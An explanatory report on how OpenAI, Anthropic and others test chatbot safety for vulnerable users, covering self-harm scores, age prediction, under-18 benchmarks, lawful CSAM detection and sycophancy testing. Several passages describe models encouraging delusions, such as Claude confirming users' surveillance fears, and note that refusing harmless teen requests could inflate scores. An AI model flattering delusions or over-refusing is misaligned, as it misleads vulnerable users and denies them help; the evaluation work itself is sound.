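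Researchers should test the product they are drawing conclusions about. Anthropic ran its December 2025 tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies, so the scores do not describe exactly what users of its own app would have received. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the app's prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both short and long conversations. Other companies write their own instructions when they build products on Claude, so their users may not get the same protection. OpenAI also tests its models without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, although it uses the low reasoning settings that most people's conversations run on.

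Anthropic also lists using a model to grade itself or a related model as a fault. Related models learn from similar data and methods, so they may miss the same problems. If both had learned that a warm paragraph followed by a helpline number is a good answer, the grader would approve it even when the user had just explained that the helpline made things worse. In its sycophancy tests, Anthropic uses one Claude model to play the user and another model as the judge, but does not say whether the judge is also a Claude model. OpenAI does not identify the graders in its tests for distress. Using another company's model would reduce the risk but not remove it, because models from different companies can also make similar mistakes. Only a comparison with experts would reveal those mistakes.

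The tests meet some of the remaining criteria better than others:

| What Anthropic asks for | How the companies' tests compare |
|---|---|
| Separate results for mild and severe cases | Anthropic varies the severity of its longer conversations but published one overall score for each model. OpenAI's simulated-user scores do not separate mild violations from severe ones. |
| At least 100 complex conversations, or 1,000 single prompts | OpenAI used more than 1,000 conversations for each area in October 2025. It gives no number for its simulated-user tests. |
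| Results that vary little between runs | GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% for self-harm in OpenAI's May 2026 results and 81.6% in those from August. |
| Scores that distinguish between leading models | Single prompts fail, with four Claude models between 97.2% and 99.3%. |
| Images and audio where they matter | OpenAI tests images separately. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided disallowed replies in 92.3% of the self-harm cases. |

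The precision of a score depends heavily on sample size. With 100 conversations, a result of 86 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a model that scored 80 percent might be just as good. With 1,000 conversations, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

GPT-5.3 Instant's score changed by more than most of the differences OpenAI reports between models. OpenAI advises readers to compare only scores from the same table, so a family or a regulator can't compare scores across system cards to find out whether ChatGPT has become safer over a year.

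Anthropic also asks researchers to account for differences between languages and regions, including slang, coded terms and the crisis services available. Its own December 2025 results and OpenAI's simulated-user scores are not broken down by language or region. A model could do well in English and still miss a Portuguese idiom for wanting to die, or give a user in Lagos a crisis line that works only in the United States.

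## Recognising under-18 users and testing how models treat them

ChatGPT applies its under-18 protections only to accounts that OpenAI knows or believes belong to minors. A 14-year-old whose account looks like an adult's gets the adult rules, even if the model treats teenagers well in tests. A child's protection therefore depends on how often OpenAI recognises minors and how reliably the model follows the stricter rules. OpenAI publishes scores for the model's behaviour but has said little about how well it recognises minors.

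### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Users give a date of birth when they sign up, but a child can easily give a false one. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to check users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about.

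None of these signals is reliable alone. Teachers are offline during the same school hours as pupils, and parents may ask about algebra homework. OpenAI does not explain how it weighs the signals. A full explanation would let outsiders judge the method, but it would also help teenagers evade it.

The age estimate can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for months may be moved to ChatGPT for Teens. The account stays active, and OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify the user's age. ChatGPT stops showing ads and applies the teenage rules, which also reduce gore and content about risky viral challenges. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or lacks information.

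The account settings show only two categories, under 18 and 18 or older. A 10-year-old should not be on ChatGPT, but would get protections written for teenagers unless OpenAI separately identifies the child as under 13.

### How an adult corrects a mistake

An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the protections and stops running age prediction on that account.

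When OpenAI announced the plan, it acknowledged "a privacy compromise for adults" but called it worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Some adults will refuse to send a selfie to a company they have never heard of and will stay in the teenage version. A young-looking 19-year-old may also fail the selfie check and need an ID.

In January, OpenAI promised that adults wrongly placed in the under-18 version would always have a fast, simple way to restore full access. But OpenAI now says on its help page that verification is not available to every account, and that a temporary fault shows the option to some people who cannot use it. Adults who were moved out of the adult version after an updated age estimate can still verify at any time.

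Verification can also lead to a minor being treated as an adult. If a teenager gets an older sibling to take the selfie and the check succeeds, OpenAI will not run age prediction on the account again. The same is true when a parent verifies an account and then lets a child use it.

### What the errors add up to

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 accounts, 10 percent belong to minors. A system correctly flags 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults.

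| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system misses 10,000 minors and restricts 45,000 adults. It misclassifies adults at half the rate of minors, but adults still hold a third of the restricted accounts because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

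Systems of this kind usually give each account a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be before it acts. Lowering that threshold identifies more minors but also restricts more adults. The next table uses invented but plausible error rates for the same million accounts.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
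| High | 70% | 1% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 89% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| Low | 97% | 15% | 3,000 | 135,000 | 42% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one protects 20,000 more minors and restricts 36,000 more adults, or about two adults for each extra minor. Moving from the middle to the low threshold protects 7,000 more minors and restricts another 90,000 adults, or about 13 for each extra minor. The choice of threshold also depends on how much the adult version harms a teenager and how much the teenage version inconveniences an adult.

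A single accuracy figure would be of little use, since a system that treated everybody as an adult would classify 90 percent of these accounts correctly. Precision also depends on the share of users who are minors. If only 2 percent of the accounts belonged to minors, the original system would restrict 49,000 adults and 18,000 minors, so almost three in four restricted accounts would belong to adults.

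Averages can also hide low detection rates at the ages that are hardest to recognise. A system that identified 98 percent of users aged 13 to 15 as minors, but only 82 percent of those aged 16 and 17, would average 90 percent if the two groups were the same size. A useful report would give the share of minors identified at each age and the share of adults wrongly flagged, with separate figures for adults in their late teens and early twenties.

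OpenAI admits that age prediction "is not perfect", but neither its January announcement nor its help page gives any of these figures. The company said in January that it was learning from the rollout which signals improve accuracy. However, age verification mainly reveals adults who were mistaken for minors. Minors who were mistaken for adults have little reason to verify their age, since the adult version has fewer restrictions. If two-thirds of the 45,000 misjudged adults in the example verified their age, 15,000 would remain restricted, and the 10,000 missed minors would still be on the adult version.

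To count the minors its system misses, a company needs accounts whose owners' ages it already knows. It could recruit families, obtain consent from parents and children, and check how the system classifies the children's accounts. If the system correctly identified 90 percent of 400 minors, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. Like other studies that need parental consent, this one would miss teenagers who hide their use. Outside testers have found that systems do not always move their test accounts to the teenage version.

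### Barring minors instead

Anthropic does not offer a teenage version of Claude's app. Users must confirm their age, and if someone mentions being under 18 in a conversation, a classifier flags the account for review before Anthropic decides whether to disable it. In December 2025 the company said it was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age. Briefly's *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage* covered this work alongside OpenAI's plans.

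An adult mistaken for a minor loses some features on ChatGPT but could lose their Anthropic account and everything in it. In the example, automatically closing accounts at the middle threshold would shut out 45,000 adults. Anthropic therefore has good reason to act only on strong evidence and to review cases first, but the stronger the evidence it requires, the more minors it will leave on a product it considers unsuitable for them.

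A ban also cannot protect a child who moves to another chatbot. Its advantage is that it does not imply the product is safe for teenagers, a claim Anthropic would otherwise have to test and defend.

Google's approach on YouTube is closer to OpenAI's. YouTube estimates users' ages and limits accounts it believes belong to minors, and adults can restore their access. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026), the system has wrongly flagged "countless" adult accounts. This suggests that such errors are common enough to annoy people, but nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many accounts YouTube checked. Minors whom the system missed would not complain in the same way, so press coverage will tend to make any such system look too strict.

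### OpenAI's under-18 tests

In August 2026 OpenAI published its first tests of how its models treat users under 18. Like the company's main tests, they use hard cases from real ChatGPT conversations, including adversarial ones. They cover six categories and measure the share of replies that comply with the stricter policies for teenagers.

OpenAI compared the new GPT-5.6 models with earlier versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. Luna is the smaller of the new models.

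| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and services, dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |

Every model scored lowest on eating disorders. GPT-5.5 Instant broke the rules in more than a third of the hard cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol still broke them in nearly a fifth. This is probably partly because these requests often resemble ordinary questions about food and exercise, while a request for sexual roleplay is easier to recognise. Sol scored lower than the June model only on emotional reliance, by 1.6 points.

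OpenAI reports that none of the differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions was statistically significant, which is surprising for a rise of 17 points. By the usual 5 percent standard, chance could explain a rise that large only if the test had about 50 independent cases or fewer. Some of the scores are too close together to come from 50 single replies, so OpenAI may have graded several replies to each prompt, which would not add independent cases. It may also have used a more cautious statistical test. OpenAI does not give the number of cases, so readers cannot tell whether the model has improved at handling eating disorders in general or only on a few dozen prompts.

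These scores are also not comparable with those for adults, because the two sets of tests use different cases and different rules. On OpenAI's general tests, Sol scored 93.4 percent for self-harm and 76.5 percent for gore. Both scores are lower than in the under-18 tests, but this does not show that teenagers get safer replies. The general tests do show that Sol handled gore and sexual content worse than the model it replaced. OpenAI relies partly on safeguards outside the model to limit such content, with extra restrictions for users it believes are under 18.

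The under-18 scores also do not measure needless refusals, so a model could raise its eating disorder score by declining to discuss food with anyone under 18, including a teenager in recovery who needs help planning lunch. OpenAI does not report these refusals separately either. It could add harmless teenage requests to each category and publish a score for them alongside the existing one.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI built the under-18 rules into post-training. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in two categories: eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The June model had scored lowest in those two, so they had the most room for improvement. Later that month, OpenAI added results for two cheaper models. GPT-6 Sol scored higher than its predecessor in all six categories, and GPT-6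 Luna did so in five. Luna scored slightly lower on self-harm, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Improvements in nearly every category across three models are better evidence of progress than one high score. But the models share training methods, and OpenAI wrote the policies, chose the cases and ran the tests.

### Why the scores are not everyday failure rates

As OpenAI cautions, these scores do not describe typical use. A failure rate of 19 percent on hard eating disorder cases does not mean that one in five teenagers who ask about food gets a dangerous answer. To estimate the everyday rate, a researcher would also need to know how common the hard cases are:

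everyday failures from hard cases = share of messages that are hard cases × failure rate on those cases

OpenAI has published no figure for how common hard eating disorder cases are among teenagers' messages. If they made up one message in 10,000, a failure rate of 19.2 percent would mean about 2 bad replies per 100,000 messages. If they were ten times as common, it would mean about 19. Failures in easier conversations would add to these totals.

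Deployment simulation could estimate how often a model breaks the rules for teenagers in everyday use. In July, OpenAI used it to forecast, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. OpenAI could make the same kind of forecast from conversations on teenagers' accounts, using its rules for teenagers. Errors in estimating age would put some adults in the sample, but the result would be closer to what families want to know.

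The scores also apply only when the system has recognised the user as a minor. OpenAI tested Astra with the under-18 protections in place, so the test does not cover teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults. If minors had 1,000 hard eating disorder conversations and age prediction caught 90 percent of the users, about 900 conversations would fall under the teenage rules. At Sol's score, the model would follow those rules in 727 of them. The other 100 would fall under the adult rules, which might permit a strict diet plan. Better training can reduce failures among the 900 but may do little for the rest. To help the minors in those conversations, OpenAI would have to recognise more minors or make the adult rules safer.

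Even so, OpenAI's scores are more informative than a simple pass. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had met the company's launch thresholds for child safety, but gave neither the thresholds nor the scores. Readers therefore can't tell how demanding the thresholds were or how narrowly the model met them. OpenAI's results at least show that eating disorders are a weak point, which readers can ask the company about.

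### Academic tests for children

University researchers cannot see teenagers' private conversations with ChatGPT, so they build benchmarks, fixed sets of test prompts that anyone can run on several models. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), an early benchmark by Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, has 200 adversarial prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, drawing on existing collections of prompts written to attack AI models. People judged whether each attack had worked and rated the quality of the refusal from 0 to 5. The researchers found serious weaknesses in leading models of the time.

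The benchmark covers ages that OpenAI's tests for teenagers do not. But it has 200 prompts, which leaves few for each risk at each age, and it scores responses on a refusal scale, which is a poor way to judge conversations in which the child needs help.

*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that tested 47 models on 1,283 prompts written for three age groups (0 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 18). The prompts cover risks including emotional dependence, privacy and the imitation of dangerous behaviour. Models that scored higher for interactivity tended to score lower for age appropriateness (a correlation of −0.48). This suggests that a style that keeps a child talking may conflict with what suits the child's age. However, the correlation is across different models, so it does not prove that making one model more interactive would make it less suitable.

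*KIDBench*, released in May 2026, found that cues about a user's age change models' safety scores, so a benchmark's result can depend on whether its prompts mention an age. If every prompt begins with "I'm 11", the test measures how a model treats children who announce their age, which many children won't do. When prompts give no sign of age, a model may reasonably answer as it would an adult, and a low score could reflect missing information more than poor judgement.

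This matters particularly for ChatGPT, where information about age comes mainly from the account. Researchers usually send benchmark prompts straight to a model rather than through a teenager's account, so ChatGPT's under-18 protections may never turn on. Their results would then apply to the underlying model, or to another company's product built on it, but not to ChatGPT for Teens. A fairer comparison would run each prompt three times: with no sign of age, with an age stated in the message, and through an account the company treats as a minor's. The differences would show how much protection comes from the stated age and how much from the account.

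*QH-Bench*, released in September, focuses on Chinese adolescents. A benchmark written in English cannot show whether a model understands how a teenager in China would hint at self-harm or describe family pressure, and a translation may lose the hint even if it keeps the literal meaning.

### Who writes the child's lines

In most of these tests, adults or language models write the messages that are supposed to come from children, and researchers rarely check them against real ones. The youngest group in *SproutBench* is an extreme case, since most children under 6 cannot type a question. Collections of attack prompts have a different problem, because they were written to defeat a model's safeguards, which a curious 12-year-old is usually not trying to do.

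Test prompts written by adults could make a model look better or worse than it is in ordinary use. An adult who writes "I am 13 and I have been making myself vomit after meals" gives the model both the age and the symptom. A real 13-year-old might ask only whether brushing your teeth too much is bad for them, and a model that handles the first message perfectly could miss the risk in the second. An adversarial prompt may be far more sophisticated than anything a child would write, which would make the model look worse.

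Researchers have found problems in real conversations that could easily be absent from invented ones. For example, pupils in Google's tutoring trial were impatient, and Yu and colleagues had to add seven risks to their list.

OpenAI's tests have the advantage of being based on real use. But the company does not say how many of the original messages came from minors, how it established their ages, or how much it rewrote the messages. Outsiders cannot read the test cases, and publishing them could expose the people who wrote the original messages.

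Researchers could check whether a test's invented messages are realistic without publishing any child's conversation. They could mix the invented messages with real ones from young people who had agreed to share their chats, then ask teachers and child psychologists to pick out the invented ones. If the experts could do this easily, the invented messages would be a poor substitute for real ones. Researchers could also ask teenagers to put the milder prompts in their own words, then run both versions on the same model. If the model failed much more often on the teenagers' versions, scores from the adult-written prompts would be too high.

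## Researching child sexual abuse material within the law

Developers can write test messages about self-harm or eating disorders, have a model answer them and show the answers to outside experts. They can't do this with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because most countries make it a crime to possess it, and many also ban creating it with AI. A researcher could go to prison for collecting abuse images to build a test set, or for asking an image generator for such an image and getting it.

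OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law forbids red teaming a model with CSAM, even simulated material, which makes the company's safeguards harder to test. The law is less of an obstacle to research on detection, because researchers can test a detector on existing abuse images, which a few organisations can lawfully hold. Testing an image generator directly would require creating new ones.

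### Keeping the material out of training data

OpenAI removes CSAM from its training data so that its models do not learn to produce it, and reports confirmed cases. The best-known failure to keep such images out of training data involved LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than 5 billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list linked to more than 3,200 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000.

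The Stanford team worked within the law by using software to pick out likely images and comparing their digital fingerprints with those of known material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped to verify the results. The suspected images made up less than one in a million of the dataset's links, far too few to find by browsing. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this could not change models already trained on the original.

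### Detecting known and new images

The most widely used tool for fingerprint matching, also called hash matching, is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009. OpenAI matches uploads against Thorn's library and against images its own child safety team has flagged. Matching is useful even for a chatbot, because some users upload existing abuse images and ask the model to describe them.

Companies use classifiers to detect new images, which fingerprints cannot identify. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed CSAM, usually with help from an organisation legally allowed to hold it. Others avoid the need for illegal training data by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The combined method can miss images in which the child's face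 is hidden or there is no explicit nudity.

When OpenAI finds CSAM, or a request for it, it bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, the US reporting hotline. If there are signs of ongoing abuse, OpenAI's staff investigate further and send another report. In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings for people who try to find abuse material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI deletes the conversation, pauses access for 24 hours and directs the person to specialist help.

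### Testing an image generator indirectly

For most kinds of harmful image, a developer can try to make the model produce them and count how many get past its safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes such a test. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce violating images across all its safety categories, such as violence and sexual content. An AI grader judged each image ten times. OpenAI then checked how many of the violating images its safeguards would have stopped by blocking either the request or the image.

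| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the check on requests | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the check on images | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The safeguards caught a smaller share of violating images in thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it generates an image. But the model also produced far fewer violating images in that mode, so undetected violations made up less than 1 percent of all images in either mode.

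These scores do not measure protection against CSAM. OpenAI could not lawfully run the same test for CSAM because the method begins by generating the images. The company mentions separate evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors but does not publish their results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company kept the same basic safeguards and added to them.

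Developers can test how well a system screens written requests without generating any images. They write requests that the system should refuse, run them through the text classifier and count how many it blocks. This measures the screening safely, though laws on written material also vary. It doesn't measure what the image generator would produce if a request got through. In OpenAI's general test, checking requests alone missed 23 percent of violating images in standard mode and 52 percent in thinking mode.

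Another substitute is to test related lawful abilities separately, by checking whether a model makes sexual images of adults and whether it makes realistic, ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both is a greater concern, because image generators can combine things they learned separately. However, the test only estimates a risk and can't show how often the model would produce abuse images or whether its safeguards would stop them.

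Developers can also hire specialists such as Thorn, which offers red teaming focused on child sexual abuse and different types of offender. Its experts know what offenders look for, which most AI researchers do not, but they are still bound by the law.

### Authorised testing in the UK and the US

In November 2025, the UK government proposed a legal route to direct testing. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a power for ministers to authorise AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), to check whether a model can produce CSAM before its release. The plan permits this testing but does not require it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

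The government made the proposal as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on April 29, 2026. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Tang, 2026) gave June 29 as the date the Act would take effect, but not all of it did. In August, the official text still listed the new offence of making or possessing an AI tool for creating abuse images as not in force. Ministers must also choose the authorised testers, so a company could not begin testing just because the Act had passed.

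The new offence shows why researchers need explicit permission. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person who makes or adapts a tool for creating abuse images could face up to five years in prison. A researcher who modified a model to test how easily an offender could do so might commit the offence. The Act provides defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the security services and for the regulator Ofcom. A safety researcher could argue that the work prevents crime, but would have to prove this in court as a defendant, and few companies would let their staff take that risk.

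In the United States, OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls on states to provide similar protection through a "safe harbor" for companies that work in good faith to prevent CSAM, and the company has supported a New York bill with that aim. But federal law also bans the material, so a state could protect researchers only from state prosecution.

### OpenAI's classifier card

Detection research is easier to do lawfully. In November 2026, OpenAI published its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* alongside a new classifier, which it offers free to approved organisations. A model card is a short document explaining what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for a CSAM classifier.

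The classifier estimates whether an image is CSAM and separately flags images that may be AI-generated. OpenAI trained and tested it with NCMEC on images from past cases, under controlled access. The card breaks down results by whether the image is a photograph or AI-generated, and by the estimated age, race and sex of the people shown. The classifier did worse on images of the youngest children. OpenAI has not tested it on video.

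The largest published gap in detection is by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. If real cases resemble the test set, the signal is more likely to miss abuse images of Black children than of other children.

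The cause could be the training images, the test images or both. The tags use US racial categories, which don't reliably indicate skin tone. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missed images but also produce more false alarms.

OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48 percent fewer images and find about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, which is the same finding expressed another way:

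1 ÷ (1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.9

This is an improvement, but the comparison does not show how often a flag is correct. Precision could have risen from 2 to 4 percent or from 40 to 77 percent. The comparison also leaves out abuse images that both tools missed.

Results from a test set can make precision look much better than it is in use. Suppose a classifier catches 85 percent of abuse images and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent ones. On a test set that is half abuse images, 99.9 percent of its flags would be correct. On a platform where one upload in 100,000 shows abuse, 10 million uploads would produce 85 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the flags would be correct. ROOST notes that OpenAI's card warns about this difference.

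Newsroom America, citing OpenAI's announcement, reported three early users' own results with the classifier. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The video company invideo AI banned a user in one of every four flagged cases. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children. These figures are not comparable, because the 72 percent is precision for high-confidence flags only, the 90 percent is recall for one type of image, and a ban may depend on more than the image.

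### Should every maker publish a card?

François and colleagues argued for such cards seven months before OpenAI published one. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for detecting new abuse images, with Thorn's and Google's dominating the market. A company choosing between them usually can't find out which design each one uses, let alone how well it works on AI-generated images or darker skin. It may then set the wrong threshold, hire too few reviewers or give up on the tool.

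One objection to publishing weaknesses is that offenders could exploit them. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a platform should not rely on a single safeguard. Their reply is persuasive for results like those in OpenAI's card, because an average detection rate for an age group gives an offender little help with a particular image. Exact thresholds would be more useful to offenders, but a developer can keep those secret.

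The commercial objection is harder to answer. OpenAI has now given critics and lawyers a figure of 61.3 percent, while its competitors have published nothing comparable. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that other classifiers have similar biases, but nobody outside those companies can check. If only the makers that publish their results attract criticism, others have good reason not to publish. Customers could change that by asking for a model card before they adopt a tool. ROOST, which makes free safety software, already encourages this. Its review tool, Coop, has a space for each outside detector's model card and leaves the fields empty if there is no information.

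François is ROOST's founding president, and ROOST has a stake in the subject because Coop gives organisations access to OpenAI's classifier. But the argument doesn't depend on the classifier being good. The card's least flattering result is its most useful, because a platform that knows about the gap can send more of the affected images to human reviewers.

Cards alone would not show which classifier is best, because each maker would use its own test images. François and colleagues propose that a body such as NCMEC or the IWF keep one verified set on a secure server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive scores without ever handling the images. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests in its card. This approach would solve much of the problem for classifiers but not for image generators, because somebody would still have to generate the images.

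### Why reports are not a count of abuse

The IWF recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 199 in 2024. DIGIT, a technology news site, says the 2025 figure covers January to October. The government describes the 426 as reports, while DIGIT describes them as pieces of material that the IWF removed. The difference matters because one report can cover many images. DIGIT also reports that images showing children aged two or under rose from 5 to 92.

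NCMEC's totals are much larger. Its CyberTipline received about 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC had begun to let companies combine reports about the same viral image or event, so the drop of over 40 percent in reports does not mean that abuse fell by that much. NCMEC put the number of separate incidents in 2024 at about 29.2 million. For financial sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images unless the victim pays, François and colleagues put NCMEC's 2024 figure at nearly 100 reports a day.

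Counts can also rise because companies look harder. ROOST says that a few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. If free tools led some of these providers to start looking, they would find images that had been there for years. New UK rules, described in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, could have the same effect because they extend fingerprint matching to more sites, including pornography services.

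Hotline totals leave out some abuse because a child may not tell anyone, an offender may keep the images on a private computer, or a classifier may miss them. One image can also generate thousands of reports as people share it. A rise in reports of AI-generated material is still a reason for concern, especially when the images become more extreme. But to estimate how many children are harmed, researchers need surveys of young people as well as hotline data.

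### The people who review the images

Reviewing abuse images can damage an investigator's mental health, and Rodriguez and colleagues list protecting investigators from this as a benefit of classifiers. OpenAI's staff review content only after a classifier flags possible abuse, and only trained experts on the responsible teams can see it. The image company Runway checks every flagged item by hand, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*, and sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. Assuming each report came from one flagged item, Runway's reviewers would have looked at about 1,000 items if half the flags were correct, and more than 10,000 if 5 percent were.

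More precise classifiers mainly spare reviewers from looking at innocent pictures. OpenAI estimates that its new classifier would nearly halve the number of flagged images reviewers have to check, but they would still see about as many abusive ones.

Some systems limit exposure by not keeping the images. Hive's *CSAM Detection* explains that the moderation company converts each file into a list of numbers, permanently deletes the original and has its classifier score the numbers. Hive's customers may still have to review what the classifier flags. Fingerprints can limit exposure further for known images, because someone has already verified them and a company may not need another person to look at them. Thorn's services to AI developers include planning for staff wellbeing. OpenAI's 2025 account of its child safety work explains who may see flagged material, but not how the work affects them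 or what support they receive.

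## Research on false information and false beliefs

A chatbot can contribute to a false belief in three ways. It may state something untrue, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. It may agree with a false belief the user already holds, such as that a neighbour is spying on them. Or someone may use it to write falsehoods for other people, such as a fake notice that a polling place has moved. Developers test for these problems separately, because a model that answers factual questions accurately may still agree with a false claim when a user insists on it, or write propaganda on request.

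### Why some users are less likely to notice

Adults catch some of a chatbot's mistakes because they know the subject or mention the answer to somebody who does. Children have less knowledge to check an answer against, and a confident tone sways them more easily.

Isolated people have fewer others to ask whether a claim is true. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which users relied heavily on Claude. In about a quarter of them, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected.

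A person with delusions may treat a chatbot's agreement as evidence. In some of the worst conversations in that study, users who suspected they were under surveillance took each confirmation from Claude as proof and then suspected more people.

### Counting factual errors

OpenAI tests the factual accuracy of new models on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing a mistake. It removes identifying details and has the new model answer instead. It measures how often the new answer contains any factual error, and how often it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. OpenAI still used this test for its GPT-6 models in September and October 2026.

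Like OpenAI's other tests built on hard cases, this one produces much higher error rates than everyday use. For example, if 5 percent of questions are hard and a model gets half of those and 2 percent of the others wrong, its everyday error rate is 4.4 percent. If users flag the same share of errors on both kinds of question, hard questions will make up 57 percent of the flagged conversations. An equally accurate new model would then get about 29 percent of the flagged questions wrong.

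OpenAI has also used prompts meant to resemble ordinary conversations. According to the news site Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8 percent of its claims on these prompts, and 5.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure can be higher because any claim in a response with seven or eight claims could be wrong.

Some published results give only relative improvements. *Public evidence library*, a website that collects sourced claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims in flagged conversations. That indicates progress, but a parent cannot use it to work out how often a child will get a wrong answer.

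The test relies on flagged conversations, and people flag only the mistakes they notice. A 12-year-old who believes a wrong answer about medicine has no reason to flag it, so the test may miss the errors that children are most likely to believe. To find them, OpenAI could have experts check a random sample of the answers it gives on teenagers' accounts.

### Testing whether a model agrees too easily

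Some questions rest on a false assumption. For example, "Which antibiotic works best against flu?" wrongly assumes that antibiotics work against viruses. A good answer corrects the assumption. In a test of such questions, Claude Mythos Preview rejected the false assumption 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Opus 4.6 and 56.7 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

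Anthropic uses long simulated conversations to test whether a model would hold its position throughout a long conversation, because a single question cannot show this. One Claude model, the "auditor", acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test. For instance, it might play someone who becomes increasingly certain that colleagues are plotting against them. A second model, the "judge", then reads the whole transcript and scores it for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions.

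In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on both measures, where lower is better. These scores are relative, so they do not show how often any of the models encouraged a delusion. Anthropic also released Petri, a version of the tool that anyone can use to compare models. Among the leading models Anthropic tested with Petri in November 2025, its own 4.5 models had the best sycophancy scores.

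The same models did much worse when they took over conversations already under way. Anthropic gave them a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. Anthropic had not chosen the conversations for having gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction, but it concluded that all three models had significant room for improvement.

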